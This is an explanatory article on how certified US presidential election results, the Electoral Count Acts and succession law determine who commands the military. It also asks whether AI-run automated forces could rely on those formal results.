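# How certified election results determine who commands the US military, and whether automated forces could rely on them

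## From election day to command of the armed forces

The president of the United States commands the country's armed forces. A new presidential term begins at noon on 20 January after each presidential election. Who takes office depends on certificates that officials in the fifty states and the District of Columbia issue after counting ballots, and then on a count of electoral votes in Congress. In most elections these steps are a formality that few people follow.

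The formal result of an election would matter more to an automated force, in which machines run by AI do the work of soldiers and of the people who pass on orders. A human officer learns who the president is from the news and from colleagues, like everyone else, and can notice when something seems wrong. An automated force would need someone to tell it who the president is in a definite form. One obvious option is to build the machines to obey whoever the legal process certifies as the winner.

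### Who commands, and from when

Article II of the Constitution makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy" and of the state militias when the federal government calls them up. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) covers both this clause and Congress's military powers, which include raising armies, declaring war and making rules for the forces.

Under section 162 of Title 10, in the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, orders then go from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command is a standing organisation, such as Central Command, that draws forces from several services and conducts operations. Its commander, a four-star officer whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, sets the chain of command below that level. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs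 of Staff, the most prominent uniformed officer, may relay orders but does not command any forces. Forces outside the combatant commands answer to the president through the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the army, navy and air force. Congress created this structure in 1986, after failed operations in Iran and Lebanon that some observers blamed on confusion over who was in charge. The Congressional Research Service notes that a Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

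Section 162 speaks of offices. It does not tell a commander which human being is the president on a given afternoon.

Under the *Twentieth Amendment to the Constitution* (1933), the president's term ends "at noon on the 20th day of January", and the successor's term begins at the same instant. Before the amendment, terms turned over on 4 March, which left defeated presidents in office for about four months. According to a historian writing in The Conversation, that interval delayed a decisive response to the secession crisis of 1860–61, and Senator George Norris of Nebraska campaigned for sixteen years to shorten it. Sitting presidents now lose the office at noon on 20 January even if they dispute the result or nobody has yet settled who will succeed them.

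A new president appears to hold the office before taking the oath. Article II requires the oath before the president begins carrying out the duties of the office, and according to Justia's legal annotation *Oath of Office*, this wording implies that the person is already president. The Second Congress likewise treated George Washington's term as starting on 4 March 1789, although he did not take the oath until 30 April. The annotation also says that no one seriously contends that the oath adds to a president's powers.

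Recent presidents have taken the oath both before and after noon, when the term begins. In 2021 Joe Biden finished the oath at 11:48 a.m., the Press Herald reported, and constitutional experts said that this did not start his presidency twelve minutes early. In 2009 Barack Obama became president at noon, a few minutes before he took the oath. He repeated it the next day because one word had been out of order, a precaution his own lawyer considered unnecessary, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Just in case, Obama solemnly swears again*. For a few minutes in 2009, the country had a president who had not yet met the constitutional condition for acting as one. People can tolerate such a gap, but a program that checked for an oath before accepting orders would need a rule for it.

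### From ballots to a declared winner

Voters choose the president indirectly. In November each state's voters pick a slate of electors, and a candidate needs the votes of 270 of the 538 electors to win. In *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"* (2023), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein counts three election days: the popular vote, the electors' own vote about six weeks later, and the count in Congress about three weeks after that. The last two have usually been formalities, but Sunstein warns that the presidency is "not necessarily decided on, or even near, election day".

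Election-night figures are unofficial even when all precincts are shown as reporting, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026). The process of making them official starts with local officials, who conduct the canvass over the following days. They reconcile the number of ballots with the number of voters and make sure that the totals include every valid vote. They then certify the results by signing a statement that the results are a true and accurate account of the votes cast.

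The officials who certify local results vary widely by state. Examples in the Election Assistance Commission's 2022 *Guide to Election Certification* include municipal clerks in Maine, the Superior Court in each Delaware county, and Colorado boards with members from both major parties. Local deadlines in the guide ranged from one day after the election in New Hampshire to thirty days in West Virginia.

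Local officials send their certified returns to a state authority, which combines them in its own canvass and certifies the statewide result. This authority is the governor and two cabinet members in Florida, and the secretary of state in Louisiana. According to *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, state laws use the word "shall" in requiring officials to certify by a set date, and courts generally read it as imposing a duty without discretion. Dozens of local officials have nonetheless refused or threatened to refuse to certify since the 2020 election. None of these attempts succeeded, often because state courts or officials intervened.

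Certification is close to mechanical on paper, which is much of its appeal as an input for machines, but in some states it involves judgment. The Election Assistance Commission describes a Florida rule under which the state commission leaves out returns that look irregular or false if it cannot determine the true vote, so someone has to judge which returns look irregular. It also describes a Rhode Island rule that lets the state board investigate alleged errors before it certifies.

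In presidential elections, the state's executive, usually the governor, must also issue a certificate of ascertainment. The U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022) requires the certificate to name the electors the state has appointed, give the vote totals, and bear the state's seal and at least one security feature. Each state chooses its own security feature, so there is no national standard that a person or machine could use to check a certificate. These rules come from the Electoral Count Act of 1887 (the 1887 Act), as Congress rewrote it in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act). The 2022 Act also determines which certificate prevails if a state produces more than one.

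The governor sends one certificate to the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, and six duplicate originals to the electors. Archives staff check only that the certificate contains the elements the law requires, then publish it. A state can also amend its certificate after sending it. Georgia issued one on 20 November 2020 and an amended one on 7 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024).

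In mid-December, each state's electors meet as a separate group. Most states require them to pledge to vote for their party's nominee if that candidate carries the state, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that states may penalise or replace electors who break the pledge. The electors vote for president and vice president on separate ballots and sign six certificates of vote. They attach one of the governor's certificates of ascertainment to each certificate of vote and seal the pairs.

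Federal law sends these six sets to different officials to guard against loss. One goes to the vice president, who serves as president of the Senate. Two go to the state's chief election officer, two to the Archivist, and one to the federal judge for the district where the electors met. If nothing from a state has reached Washington by the fourth Wednesday in December, the president of the Senate must ask the state for its spare set and send a special messenger to the judge for another. The law provides no copy for the secretary of defense or any military officer.

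The new Congress, which takes office on 3 January, normally meets in joint session at 1 p.m. on 6 January in the House chamber. The vice president opens the certificates in alphabetical order of state and hands them to four tellers, two from each chamber, who announce that each certificate "seems to be regular in form and authentic" and read out the votes. Members may object, but only on narrow grounds and with enough signatures. The tellers then add up the votes and the vice president announces the result, as Al Gore did in 2001 after losing the election. The vice president has no power to settle disputes alone.

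### Certifying and counting

According to the Congressional Research Service, certification happens in the states, while Congress verifies the states' papers and counts the votes in them. People commonly say that Congress "certifies" the election on 6 January, and this loose usage appears even in official material. The 2022 guide from the Election Assistance Commission puts the electors' meeting and the joint session in a column headed "Federal Certification".

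Someone who certifies a vote total vouches for it and is supposed to have checked it against the ballots, but the joint session does no such checking. It treats the certificates as evidence of what each state has officially done, and the tellers verify that the documents are authentic. If a state has certified a wrong total, the error will normally pass through the count unless a court or the state has caught it beforehand. The accuracy of the final result therefore depends mostly on work finished weeks earlier in county offices and state capitals.

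### The calendar for 2028–29

The date rules in the U.S. Code and the Twentieth Amendment give the following timetable for the next presidential election. The Hawaii Office of Elections' *Electoral College* page already lists the meeting of that state's four electors for 2 p.m. on 19 December 2028.

| Date | Step | Who acts | Resulting paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 November 2028 | Election day | Voters | Ballots and unofficial totals |
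| Date varies by state | Local canvass and certification | County, city or town officials; in some states a court | Certified local returns |
| Date varies by state | State canvass and certification | Governor, secretary of state, board or other state authority | Certified statewide result |
| By 13 December | Formal naming of the electors | State executive, usually the governor | Certificate of ascertainment |
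| 19 December | Electors' meeting | Electors, in their own states | Certificate of vote |
| 6 January 2029 | Joint session | House and Senate, with the vice president presiding | Announcement and list of votes, entered in both chambers' journals |
| 20 January, noon | Change of term and inauguration | The new president takes the oath | None required |

Some of these dates can change. A state may extend its voting period after an extraordinary catastrophe if a law it passed before election day allows this. Congress can move the joint session by passing a law, and it did so for the counts of 1985, 1989, 1997, 2009 and 2013. An automated system with 6 January written into it would have checked for the result on the wrong day for five of the eleven counts from 1985 to 2025. Congress may move the next count too, since 6 January 2029 is a Saturday. Noon on 20 January is the only date in the table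 that the Constitution sets.

The incumbent commands the armed forces for all 74 days from election day to that noon, whether they won, lost or did not run. A defeated president remains the lawful commander for 38 days after the deadline for the states' certificates, and for 14 days after the vice president announces another candidate's victory to Congress. The president-elect has no place in the chain of command during that time.

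### What the formal answer consists of

The certificates and the count identify the next president, but power transfers automatically under the Constitution at noon on 20 January. No official signs a document handing over command of the armed forces. On an ordinary inauguration day the two mechanisms give the same result, so nobody has reason to distinguish them.

If automated forces obeyed "the certified winner" from the moment of certification, then in a year when the incumbent had lost, they would stop obeying their lawful commander in December or early January and take orders from someone with no authority to give them. The phrase also doesn't refer to any single document. A state's certificate of ascertainment names its electors, and its certificate of vote records how they voted. There are 51 pairs of these certificates, one for each state and one for the District of Columbia. The only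 national statement is the vice president's announcement, which the U.S. Code calls "a sufficient declaration of the persons, if any, elected".

The words "if any" cover a count that ends without a winner, in which case the law has to supply an acting president. Otherwise, if the incumbent serves out the term, a workable version of the rule would be roughly to obey the incumbent until noon on 20 January, and after that the person the joint session declared elected.

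That rule is precise, rests largely on public records, and leaves no room for a general or a programmer to choose the president. It also makes the force only as trustworthy as the clerks, governors, judges and members of Congress who determine the result, and they do so while the incumbent, who may have just lost, still commands the military. Whether the rule is good enough depends on how reliably the process produces exactly one name by noon on 20 January, and how likely that name is to be the one an honest count of the lawful votes would have produced.

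## What the 1887 and 2022 laws say about which certificate counts

The Constitution gives Congress almost no guidance on what to do with a doubtful certificate. Under the Twelfth Amendment, the president of the Senate opens the certificates "and the votes shall then be counted". The amendment does not specify who counts the votes, or how to choose if a state sends two sets of certificates. Congress filled the gap with the 1887 Act, which governed every count from 1889 to 2021. The 2022 Act rewrote most of it.

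### The 1887 Act

Congress passed the 1887 Act in response to the Hayes–Tilden election of 1876, when several states sent rival returns. Siegel (2004), in *The Conscientious Congressman's Guide to the Electoral Count Act of 1887*, describes the dilemma that occupied the Act's drafters for fourteen years. Someone had to make the final decision on a disputed vote, but the drafters believed that no person or institution would decide neutrally in a close election. They tried to leave the decision to the states wherever they could.

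Under the "safe harbor" rule in the U.S. Code's *Determination of controversy as to appointment of electors* (1994), Congress had to treat a state's final decision in a dispute over its electors as "conclusive" if the state met two conditions. It had to have enacted a procedure for resolving such disputes, in court or elsewhere, before election day, and it had to reach its decision at least six days before the electors met. A state that missed that deadline could still have its votes counted, but without this protection.

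The U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (1997) contains the old rule for a state that sent more than one return, meaning more than one set of electoral votes. What Congress had to do depended on how far the state had settled the matter:

- If a timely state decision had identified one set of electors, Congress had to count that set.
- If two state authorities, such as a court and a canvassing board, each claimed to have made the decision, Congress counted the set that both houses agreed had the lawful authority's backing.
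- If no state authority had decided, Congress counted the set that both houses agreed came from lawful electors.

The houses voted separately on these questions. If they disagreed, Congress had to count the electors whom the governor had certified under the state's seal.

If a state sent only one return, Congress could reject its votes only if both houses agreed. But one senator and one representative together could force both houses to stop and debate an objection.

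### Problems with the old wording

Siegel calls the 1887 Act "turgid and repetitious" and notes that one 275-word sentence contains many of its main rules. John Burgess, a leading political scientist of the time, found the language "very confused, almost unintelligible". Siegel lists Al Gore, several members of Congress and the Supreme Court among those who misread the Act during the 2000 dispute over Florida.

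The most dangerous uncertainty was which cases the tie-breaker covered. Suppose a state's courts settled a contest in favour of candidate A before the deadline, but the governor certified candidate B's electors and the two houses of Congress split. The Congressional Research Service's *Counting Electoral Votes* (2020) concluded that the courts' decision should probably prevail, but conceded that the provision was "not free from doubt". If the governor's certificate prevailed instead, a governor with the support of one house could have given the state to the loser.

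It was also unclear when a state had made a final decision. *Administering Presidential Elections and Counting Electoral Votes After Trump v. Anderson* (Muller 2025) contrasts Iowa, where the court must rule six days before the electors meet and nobody can appeal, with states that allowed challenges to continue after the electors had voted. Lawsuits could therefore leave a result unsettled, or at least make it seem unsettled.

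The drafters disagreed about fraud. Sunstein found that some senators argued Congress could question a state's decision if it resulted from fraud. In the House, a representative argued that Congress had to count a state's only certificate even if every member knew it named the wrong electors.

The Act also had no rule for how rejecting votes affected the number needed to win, which is a majority of "the whole number of Electors appointed". In 1873 Congress rejected the votes of Arkansas and Louisiana but apparently still included those states in the whole number. In 1865 it had left out from that number a Nevada elector who failed to vote. Neither choice affected who won, so nobody had to settle the question.

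Members of Congress sometimes ignored even the clear parts of the 1887 law. A post on the Election Law Blog argues that every objection since 2000 violated the duty to accept a state's final decision as conclusive.

### What makes a certificate valid now

The 2022 Act replaces the safe harbor with a fixed deadline. The state's executive must issue the certificate of ascertainment at least six days before the electors meet, following state laws in place before election day. Congress also repealed an 1845 provision that let a state legislature decide how to appoint electors later if an election had "failed to make a choice". Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2024) explains that some partisans had wrongly treated slow counting or disputes over voting procedures as such a failure.

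Under the current U.S. Code, "executive" means the governor, or the mayor in the District of Columbia. A different state official can perform the executive's duties only if state law or the state constitution, as in effect on election day, expressly required it. A legislature that dislikes the result therefore cannot give the power to sign the certificate to a friendlier official afterwards.

The state's seal, which the old tie-breaker also required, and a security feature the state chooses, such as a watermark, offer limited protection. They can help show that a certificate came from the governor's office, but a governor who signed for the wrong electors would have access to both. The Act does not require a state to use a digital signature, publish a description of the security feature or explain to Congress how to test it.

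A certificate that meets the 2022 Act's requirements is "conclusive in Congress" as to who the state's electors are. The 1887 Act instead made the state's timely decision conclusive and used the governor's certificate mainly to break ties. Under the 2022 Act, the certificate is conclusive only for the count. No provision makes it binding on the secretary of defense or military commanders, so an automated force that relied directly on governors' certificates would give them more weight than the Act does.

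### When a court can replace a certificate

A court can override the governor. If, before the day the electors meet, a state or federal court orders the executive to issue or revise a certificate, that certificate replaces any other. Hawaii's 1960 recount finished in late December, which would now be too late for a state court to order a replacement under this rule.

Congress must also accept federal courts' decisions on questions of federal law about a certificate. This clause has no cut-off date, and the Act has no rule for a decision that arrives after the electors have voted.

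The Act also created a faster process for some federal lawsuits. If a presidential or vice-presidential candidate brings a federal challenge to the issuing or sending of a certificate, three judges hear the case, two from the regional federal appeals court and one from the local district court. They must handle it as quickly as possible. Either side can then ask the Supreme Court to review the judgment directly, on a schedule meant to produce a final order by the day before the electors meet. In 2028, if a governor waited until the deadline to issue a certificate, the courts would have five days to complete both stages.

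To use the fast track, a candidate must already have a federal claim, for instance that a governor who manipulated the certificate violated the constitutional right to due process or equal protection. Senator Susan Collins, who led the drafting with Senator Joe Manchin, told the Senate that it "does not create a new cause of action". In Muller's reading, only a candidate whose electors would have won without the alleged error can use the fast track. Recounts and ordinary election contests stay in state court under state law. According to the Congressional Research Service, no candidate had invoked the procedure by December 2024.

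### Objections in the joint session

The 2022 Act limits the vice president to "solely ministerial duties", apart from a few tasks it explicitly assigns, such as keeping order. It also narrows which papers the vice president is to open, from all those "purporting to be certificates" of electoral votes under the 1887 Act to only those that purport to record the votes of electors appointed under a proper certificate of ascertainment. Someone still has to sort the incoming papers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the National Archives and the parliamentarians of both houses have long helped with this.

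An objection now needs the written support of one fifth of each house, normally 87 representatives and 20 senators. The two houses then separate and debate for up to two hours, with five minutes for each speaker. Congress counts the disputed votes unless a majority in each house sustains the objection.

Congress debated four objections between 1887 and 2022, one in 1969, one in 2005 and two in 2021. The signature rule would have blocked all of them, because none was signed by more than eight senators or about 80 representatives. However, 33 senators and 170 representatives voted to sustain the 1969 objection, which concerned a North Carolina elector who had voted for George Wallace instead of Richard Nixon. Its backers could probably have found enough signatures if they had needed them. A large minority can therefore still force a debate if enough of its members are willing to sign.

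Members may object on only two grounds. One is that a state's electors "were not lawfully certified" under the rules for certificates of ascertainment. Protect Democracy expects this to apply rarely, for example if a vice president presented a slate that lacked a conclusive certificate. The other is that an elector's vote "has not been regularly given", which concerns how properly appointed electors voted. Sunstein's list of such defects includes:

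- a vote for someone who cannot constitutionally be president
- a vote cast on the wrong day, in the wrong place or in the wrong manner
- a vote that resulted from duress, corruption or bribery

In 1873, Congress rejected three Georgia votes for Horace Greeley, who had died before the electors met. Sunstein argues that the 2022 Act gives members of Congress no general right to object over fraud in the popular vote. Such a claim has to go through state law and the courts before it reaches Congress.

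That reading fits the structure of the Act, but Congress did not define "regularly given". Muller points out that members who objected to Arizona's votes in 2021 used the phrase while really disputing the state's certification. Since courts are unlikely to review the count, a future majority in both houses could interpret the phrase just as broadly.

Muller thinks a party is unlikely to win the presidency while the opposing party controls both houses, though Republicans controlled both when Congress counted the votes for Bill Clinton's re-election in January 1997. Muller also estimates that objections would take about two and a half hours for each state, so objecting to thirty states would take more than three days of continuous work.

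### How the ground for an objection can change the winner

Suppose candidate A has 270 electoral votes and candidate B has 268. If both houses sustain an objection to the ten votes of a state that A carried, A is left with 260. The outcome then depends on the reason Congress gave for rejecting the votes.

| Congress's decision on the ten votes | A | B | Total electors | Needed to win | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
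| Count them | 270 | 268 | 538 | 270 | A wins |
| Strike them because the electors were "not lawfully certified" | 260 | 268 | 528 | 265 | B wins |
| Strike them because the votes were not "regularly given" | 260 | 268 | 538 | 270 | Nobody wins, and the House chooses |

If the electors were not lawfully certified, the Act treats the state as having failed to appoint them and subtracts them from the total. B then has a majority of the remaining 528. The Act has no provision for subtracting electors whose votes were not regularly given. Protect Democracy says the total "presumably would not change" in that case. Muller reaches the same conclusion from the Constitution, reasoning that the state did appoint those electors even if Congress rejects their votes.

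Protect Democracy argues that shrinking the total makes it harder for Congress to deny a candidate a majority and send the election to the House. This is true for a candidate who is ahead after the objection, but in the example the same rule makes the runner-up president without a further vote.

A version of this question came up after Donald Trump won the 2024 election by 312 electoral votes to 226. In December 2024, Evan Davis and David Schulte argued in The Hill that Congress could block him from taking office. Tillman replied in *Misconstruing the Electoral Count Act* that following their advice would not have made Kamala Harris president. If Congress had rejected Trump's votes as not regularly given, she would have had 226 of 538, short of a majority. If Congress had instead declared that none of his 312 electors were lawfully certified, the total number of electors would have dropped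 to 226, and she would have had all of their votes.

No member objected when Congress counted the votes in January 2025. But a system that recalculated the winner after each ruling would need to record which votes Congress struck and why.

### Do the rules trust governors too much?

Before the 2022 reform, the Cato Institute warned about the "rogue governor" strategy, in which a governor certifies the candidate who lost. Under the old tie-breaker, such a governor might need the support of only one house of Congress. The 2022 Act seems at first to make this worse, because the governor's certificate is now conclusive even when both houses agree that it is wrong.

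Democracy Docket's *A Trap or Not* criticised the bill, arguing that without a new federal right to sue, there would be disputes about whether a federal court could order a governor to issue a correct certificate, or to do anything at all. After the 2020 election, several states argued that federal courts could not hear challenges to their results.

Supporters replied that only a lawful certificate is conclusive. The Election Law Blog post points out that a governor who certified the loser would be breaking the state law that the certificate has to follow. A separate post on the blog, also defending the bill, addressed the Wall Street Journal's question of whether courts could force a governor to produce a true certificate as well as strike down a false one. The Act provides for certificates that a court orders the executive to issue. Bauer and Goldsmith added that the text already obliges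 Congress to follow federal court rulings when it counts electoral votes. Berry and Craig (2022) also saw fast judicial review as the backstop against officials who obstruct certification.

The supporters have the better reading of the text, but Democracy Docket's doubt about federal courts has some merit. Muller thinks a federal court probably could not order state officials to follow state law, under which most disputes about a vote count arise. State courts can, and they can also enforce the clear duty that the Act gives governors. Much therefore depends on state judges acting within days.

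If the courts fail to act in time, Congress cannot fully correct an unlawful certification. In the same election, A should win by 270 to 268. If the governor of a ten-vote state that A carried certifies B's electors, B leads by 278 to 260 instead. If both houses agree that the certification was unlawful, they can strike the ten votes, but B still wins with 268 out of 528. Congress cannot count the votes of A's electors from that state instead, because those electors have no valid certificate. Under the 1887 Act, the two houses could have agreed to count those votes if A's electors had also sent them in and the state had not settled the dispute.

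A governor who refused to certify anyone could produce the same result. The state would have no lawfully appointed electors, the total would fall to 528, and B would win even if no one in Congress objected. A court could order the governor to sign, but the Act does not name a substitute if the governor defies the order. Any remedy would have to come from state law or the court's own powers.

### Can one Congress bind the next?

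The other main criticism applies to both Acts. Congress cannot normally prevent a later Congress from changing its mind, and each house can set its own rules. Sunstein, who strongly supports the reform, considers this probably the best constitutional argument against it. If the argument is correct, the members who meet on 6 January could decide not to follow the 2022 Act.

Kesavan (2002), in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional*, argues that the Constitution gives Congress no power to pass a law like the 1887 Act, and that some problems with the count may need a constitutional amendment. Lawson and Beermann (2023), in *Congressional Meddling in Presidential Elections*, make a similar case against the 2022 Act. They complain that Sunstein praises it for bringing the rule of law to elections without seriously analysing whether the Constitution permits it. Berry (2022), in *The Legitimate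 Role of Congress in the Electoral Count*, defends Congress's authority to regulate the count. According to Siegel, the prevailing view in 2004 was that the 1887 Act was constitutional.

The Act's legal status affects how easily Congress could abandon its rules. If the Act is a binding statute, changing it takes a vote in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If it is a joint rule in the form of a statute, either house can withdraw from it alone. Some members who voted for the 1887 Act saw it this way, as more a moral obligation than a legal one. By then, the Senate had already acted alone to rescind an earlier joint rule on counting electoral votes.

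Congress has mostly avoided the question by agreeing to the rules again before each count. Muller explains that since the late nineteenth century the two houses have done this by passing a resolution that adopts the statutory procedure, usually without debate. He concludes that the Act binds Congress to the extent that Congress chooses to be bound, and he doubts that courts would enforce it. In 1986 a federal appeals court refused to overturn the House's decision in a disputed congressional election. Antonin Scalia, then a judge there, doubted that judges could ever make the House follow its own statute on such disputes.

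In *Reforming the Electoral Count Act*, Foley wanted Congress to commit itself in advance to leaving disputes to the courts. He compares Congress to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. But Congress could release itself from its commitment, whereas Odysseus had a crew who refused to untie him when he ordered it.

The Act still has value. Members who want to depart from it must do so openly, against rules that both parties helped to write before they knew whom the rules would favour. Muller noted in his Senate testimony on the reform bill that the 1887 Act had a similar origin, since a Republican Senate and a Democratic House agreed on it. He also argues that the statute remains the default if the two houses cannot agree on anything else. That works as long as both houses take part in the count. If one refused, the incumbent's term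 might end with no declared winner.

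## What the law provides when no winner is settled by noon on 20 January

An outgoing president cannot stay in office past noon on 20 January, even if no successor has been chosen. If the count produces no winner, the House of Representatives tries to choose a president. If it has not chosen one by noon, the vice president-elect acts as president. If there is no vice president-elect either, a statute passes the job down a list of officials that begins with the Speaker of the House. An acting president has the same command of the armed forces as an elected one.

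### Election by the House

Under the Twelfth Amendment, the House chooses the president in a contingent election when no candidate has a majority of the electors appointed. This could happen if the electors split 269–269, a strong third candidate won electoral votes, a group of electors broke their pledges, or both houses rejected votes as not "regularly given".

The House chooses the president from the three candidates with the most electoral votes, and each state's delegation casts one vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2020), a candidate needs 26 states to win. Wyoming's one representative therefore has the same voting power as California's 52, and the District of Columbia has no vote. The Senate chooses the vice president from the top two candidates for that office. Senators vote as individuals,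 and a candidate needs 51 votes to win. The two chambers could choose people from opposing tickets.

The House has chosen a president twice, and it nearly failed the first time. In 1801 Thomas Jefferson tied with his running mate, Aaron Burr. Jefferson needed nine of the sixteen states and had eight on each of the first 35 ballots, held from 11 to 17 February. He won on the 36th, after a Vermont representative who had supported Burr cast a blank ballot. The House finished fifteen days before the new term began on 4 March. Today it would normally have fourteen days in total, from the joint session on 6 January to the inauguration.

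In 1825 the House required a majority within each delegation before a state could vote for a candidate. John Quincy Adams won on the first ballot with 13 of 24 states, the minimum needed. Eighteen of New York's 34 members voted for him. If one of those 18 had switched, the state would have counted as divided and Adams would have lacked a majority.

No statute sets the rules for a contingent election, and the House could change the ones it used in 1825. Its members would adopt new rules by ordinary majority vote, so a party with most of the members could set the rules even if it did not control most of the state delegations. Bernstein, Bufalino and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating Uncertainties in the Contingent Election Process* that such a party could require each delegation to be unanimous, which would leave many states unable to vote and could deadlock the election. They also point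 out that Congress has never used its power to provide by law for the death of a candidate during a contingent election, so the dead candidate's party might have nobody left in the race.

### The vice president-elect and the Succession Act

Section 3 of the Twentieth Amendment applies if the House is still deadlocked at noon. If nobody has chosen a president, or the president-elect has failed to qualify, the vice president-elect acts as president "until a President shall have qualified". The Senate's choice of vice president could therefore decide who commands the military for days or for four years. But the Senate may deadlock too. Bernstein and colleagues note that a minority could try to block the vote with a filibuster, and that nobody knows whether the sitting vice president may break a tie, perhaps in their own favour.

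If there is no vice president-elect, section 3 lets Congress decide by law who acts as president. Congress did this in the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, now section 19 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code. The Speaker of the House is first in line, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator. Cabinet members come next, starting with the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense, then the attorney general.

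The Speaker must resign as Speaker and as a member of the House before acting as president. If the House elected a president the following week, the acting president would have to leave and would have no seat to return to. A Speaker who declined to take that risk would pass the job to the president pro tempore, who faces the same choice.

A cabinet member can act as president only if the Senate confirmed them before the vacancy arose and the House has not impeached them. This would be the outgoing president's cabinet, because cabinet members do not lose office automatically on 20 January. So a defeated president's secretary of state could lawfully take command of the armed forces if both congressional leaders stood aside. But either leader could later change their mind and displace the cabinet member acting as president.

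Before the 2024 election, Scott Anderson pointed out in Lawfare that a House majority that dislikes the winner might be tempted to exploit these rules. It could elect a Speaker on 3 January and then refuse to attend the count. Without a count, there would be no president-elect or vice president-elect, and the Speaker would be next in line. The Speaker need not be a member of the House, although every one so far has been.

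### Can the Speaker lawfully act as president?

Some constitutional scholars think Congress had no right to put its own leaders on the list. *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?* (Amar and Amar, 1995) makes the best-known case for this view. Article II lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President" when both the president and vice president have died, resigned, become unable to serve or been removed. Amar and Amar argue that "Officer" here means an officer of the United States, a term that covers executive and judicial officials but not legislators. An early draft of the clause used the longer phrase, and the committee that shortened it had no authority to change its meaning.

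They also think the resignation rule leaves the Speaker unable to act as president. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, so a Speaker who kept the House seat could not act as president. But James Madison and others believed that an officer could act as president only while holding the office that put them in line. On that reading, a Speaker who resigned would be ineligible too.

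Amar and Amar also worry about the motives of legislators in the line of succession. In 1868 the Senate tried President Andrew Johnson after the House impeached him. Johnson had no vice president, so Benjamin Wade, the Senate's president pro tempore, was next in line. Wade voted to convict, and he had apparently already chosen his cabinet.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession—Congress Clause* defends the current list. The Constitution says that the House shall choose "their Speaker and other Officers". The essay also argues that the drafters may have shortened the succession clause's wording so that Congress could choose from a wider group. In 1792 the Second Congress put both legislative leaders in the line of succession, and George Washington signed the bill, which remained law until 1886. Madison wrote that "it may be questioned" whether such leaders were officers, though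 he may have been reporting other people's arguments.

Brownell's *The Executive Branch's Longstanding Embrace of Legislative Succession to the Presidency* (2022) adds that legislators have been in the line of succession for over two-thirds of the Constitution's history. *Trump v. Anderson, Professor Akhil Reed Amar*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by a scholar who once agreed with the Amars, relies partly on the same history. But no legislator has ever acted as president under these laws, and no court has had to rule on whether one could.

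Anderson's reply in Lawfare is the most useful one for a failed election. Article II covers vacancies caused by death, resignation, removal or inability. When nobody has qualified, Congress's power comes from the Twentieth Amendment, which uses "person" where Article II uses "Officer". So even if the Amars are right about Article II, Congress could probably still name the Speaker in this case.

The objection to letting congressional leaders displace a cabinet member who is acting as president may also apply under the Twentieth Amendment. Under that amendment, the person whom Congress names acts "until a President or Vice President shall have qualified", and a Speaker who first declined to act and then changed their mind is neither. But the amendment also lets Congress decide how to select an acting president, and that power may be broad enough to allow a replacement.

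### Two presidents at 12:01

In a deadlock, everyone agrees that no one has won, and the line of succession identifies one person to act as president. The danger is greater when the sides disagree about whether anyone has won. In *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election*, Foley (2019) imagined the Senate recognising one winner and the House another, with neither giving way by noon on 20 January. Such a dispute could arise without foreign interference or fraud, from late-counted ballots in Pennsylvania or Arizona, where later counts had tended to favour Democrats. Foley wrote that in the most frightening version, the military would not know who was entitled to the nuclear codes.

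Foley urged Congress to amend the 1887 Act, and the 2022 Act has since closed much of the route he described by giving each state a single conclusive certificate. But it cannot make both houses take part in the count. Suppose that candidate A has 270 electoral votes and B has 268, and that B's party narrowly controls the House:

1. On 3 January the House elects a Speaker from B's party.
2. On 6 January the joint session begins. Partway through the count, B's supporters walk out, leaving less than half of the House in the chamber.
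3. The vice president carries on. The tellers finish adding up the votes, and the vice president announces that A has won.
4. The House majority declares the count void. The Twelfth Amendment requires the president of the Senate to open the certificates "in the presence of the Senate and House of Representatives", and the majority argues that a House without a quorum was not present.
5. At noon on 20 January the incumbent's term ends. A takes the oath as president. The Speaker resigns from the House and takes the oath as acting president.
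6. At 12:01 each of them sends an order to the secretary of defense.

A seems to have the better claim. All 270 votes rest on conclusive certificates, and the U.S. Code makes the vice president's announcement a sufficient declaration of who won. The 2022 Act also requires the joint session to finish the count before it dissolves. But the Speaker has an arguable case. Neither the Constitution nor the statute sets how many members must attend, and if the House can set aside the Act's procedures, it may not have to stay until the end. Lawfare mentions two possible answers: that "presence" does not require a quorum, or that the statutory order for Congress to be in session creates a presumption of one. No court has ruled on either.

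If the count was void and the Amars are right that the Constitution bars legislators from the line of succession, the outgoing secretary of state might become a third claimant, as acting president. Brownell recalls that when Covid-19 reached the White House staff in 2020, commentators discussed a similar contest between Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo if both the president and vice president fell ill.

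A late court ruling could create rival claims even without a walkout. Under the 2022 Act, a court cannot order a replacement certificate once the electors have met. But a federal court might find on 15 January that a state's certificate had violated federal law, and the Act has no rule for what would follow if Congress had already counted the votes. A would then rely on the finished count, and B on the judgment.

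Machines programmed to obey the person whom the joint session declared elected would obey A in the walkout example, with no check for whether anyone disputed the declaration. If the vice president had stopped when the House left, the rule would return no name. The machines would then need a way to know whether the Speaker had resigned and taken the oath, and whether anyone higher in the line of succession had since qualified.

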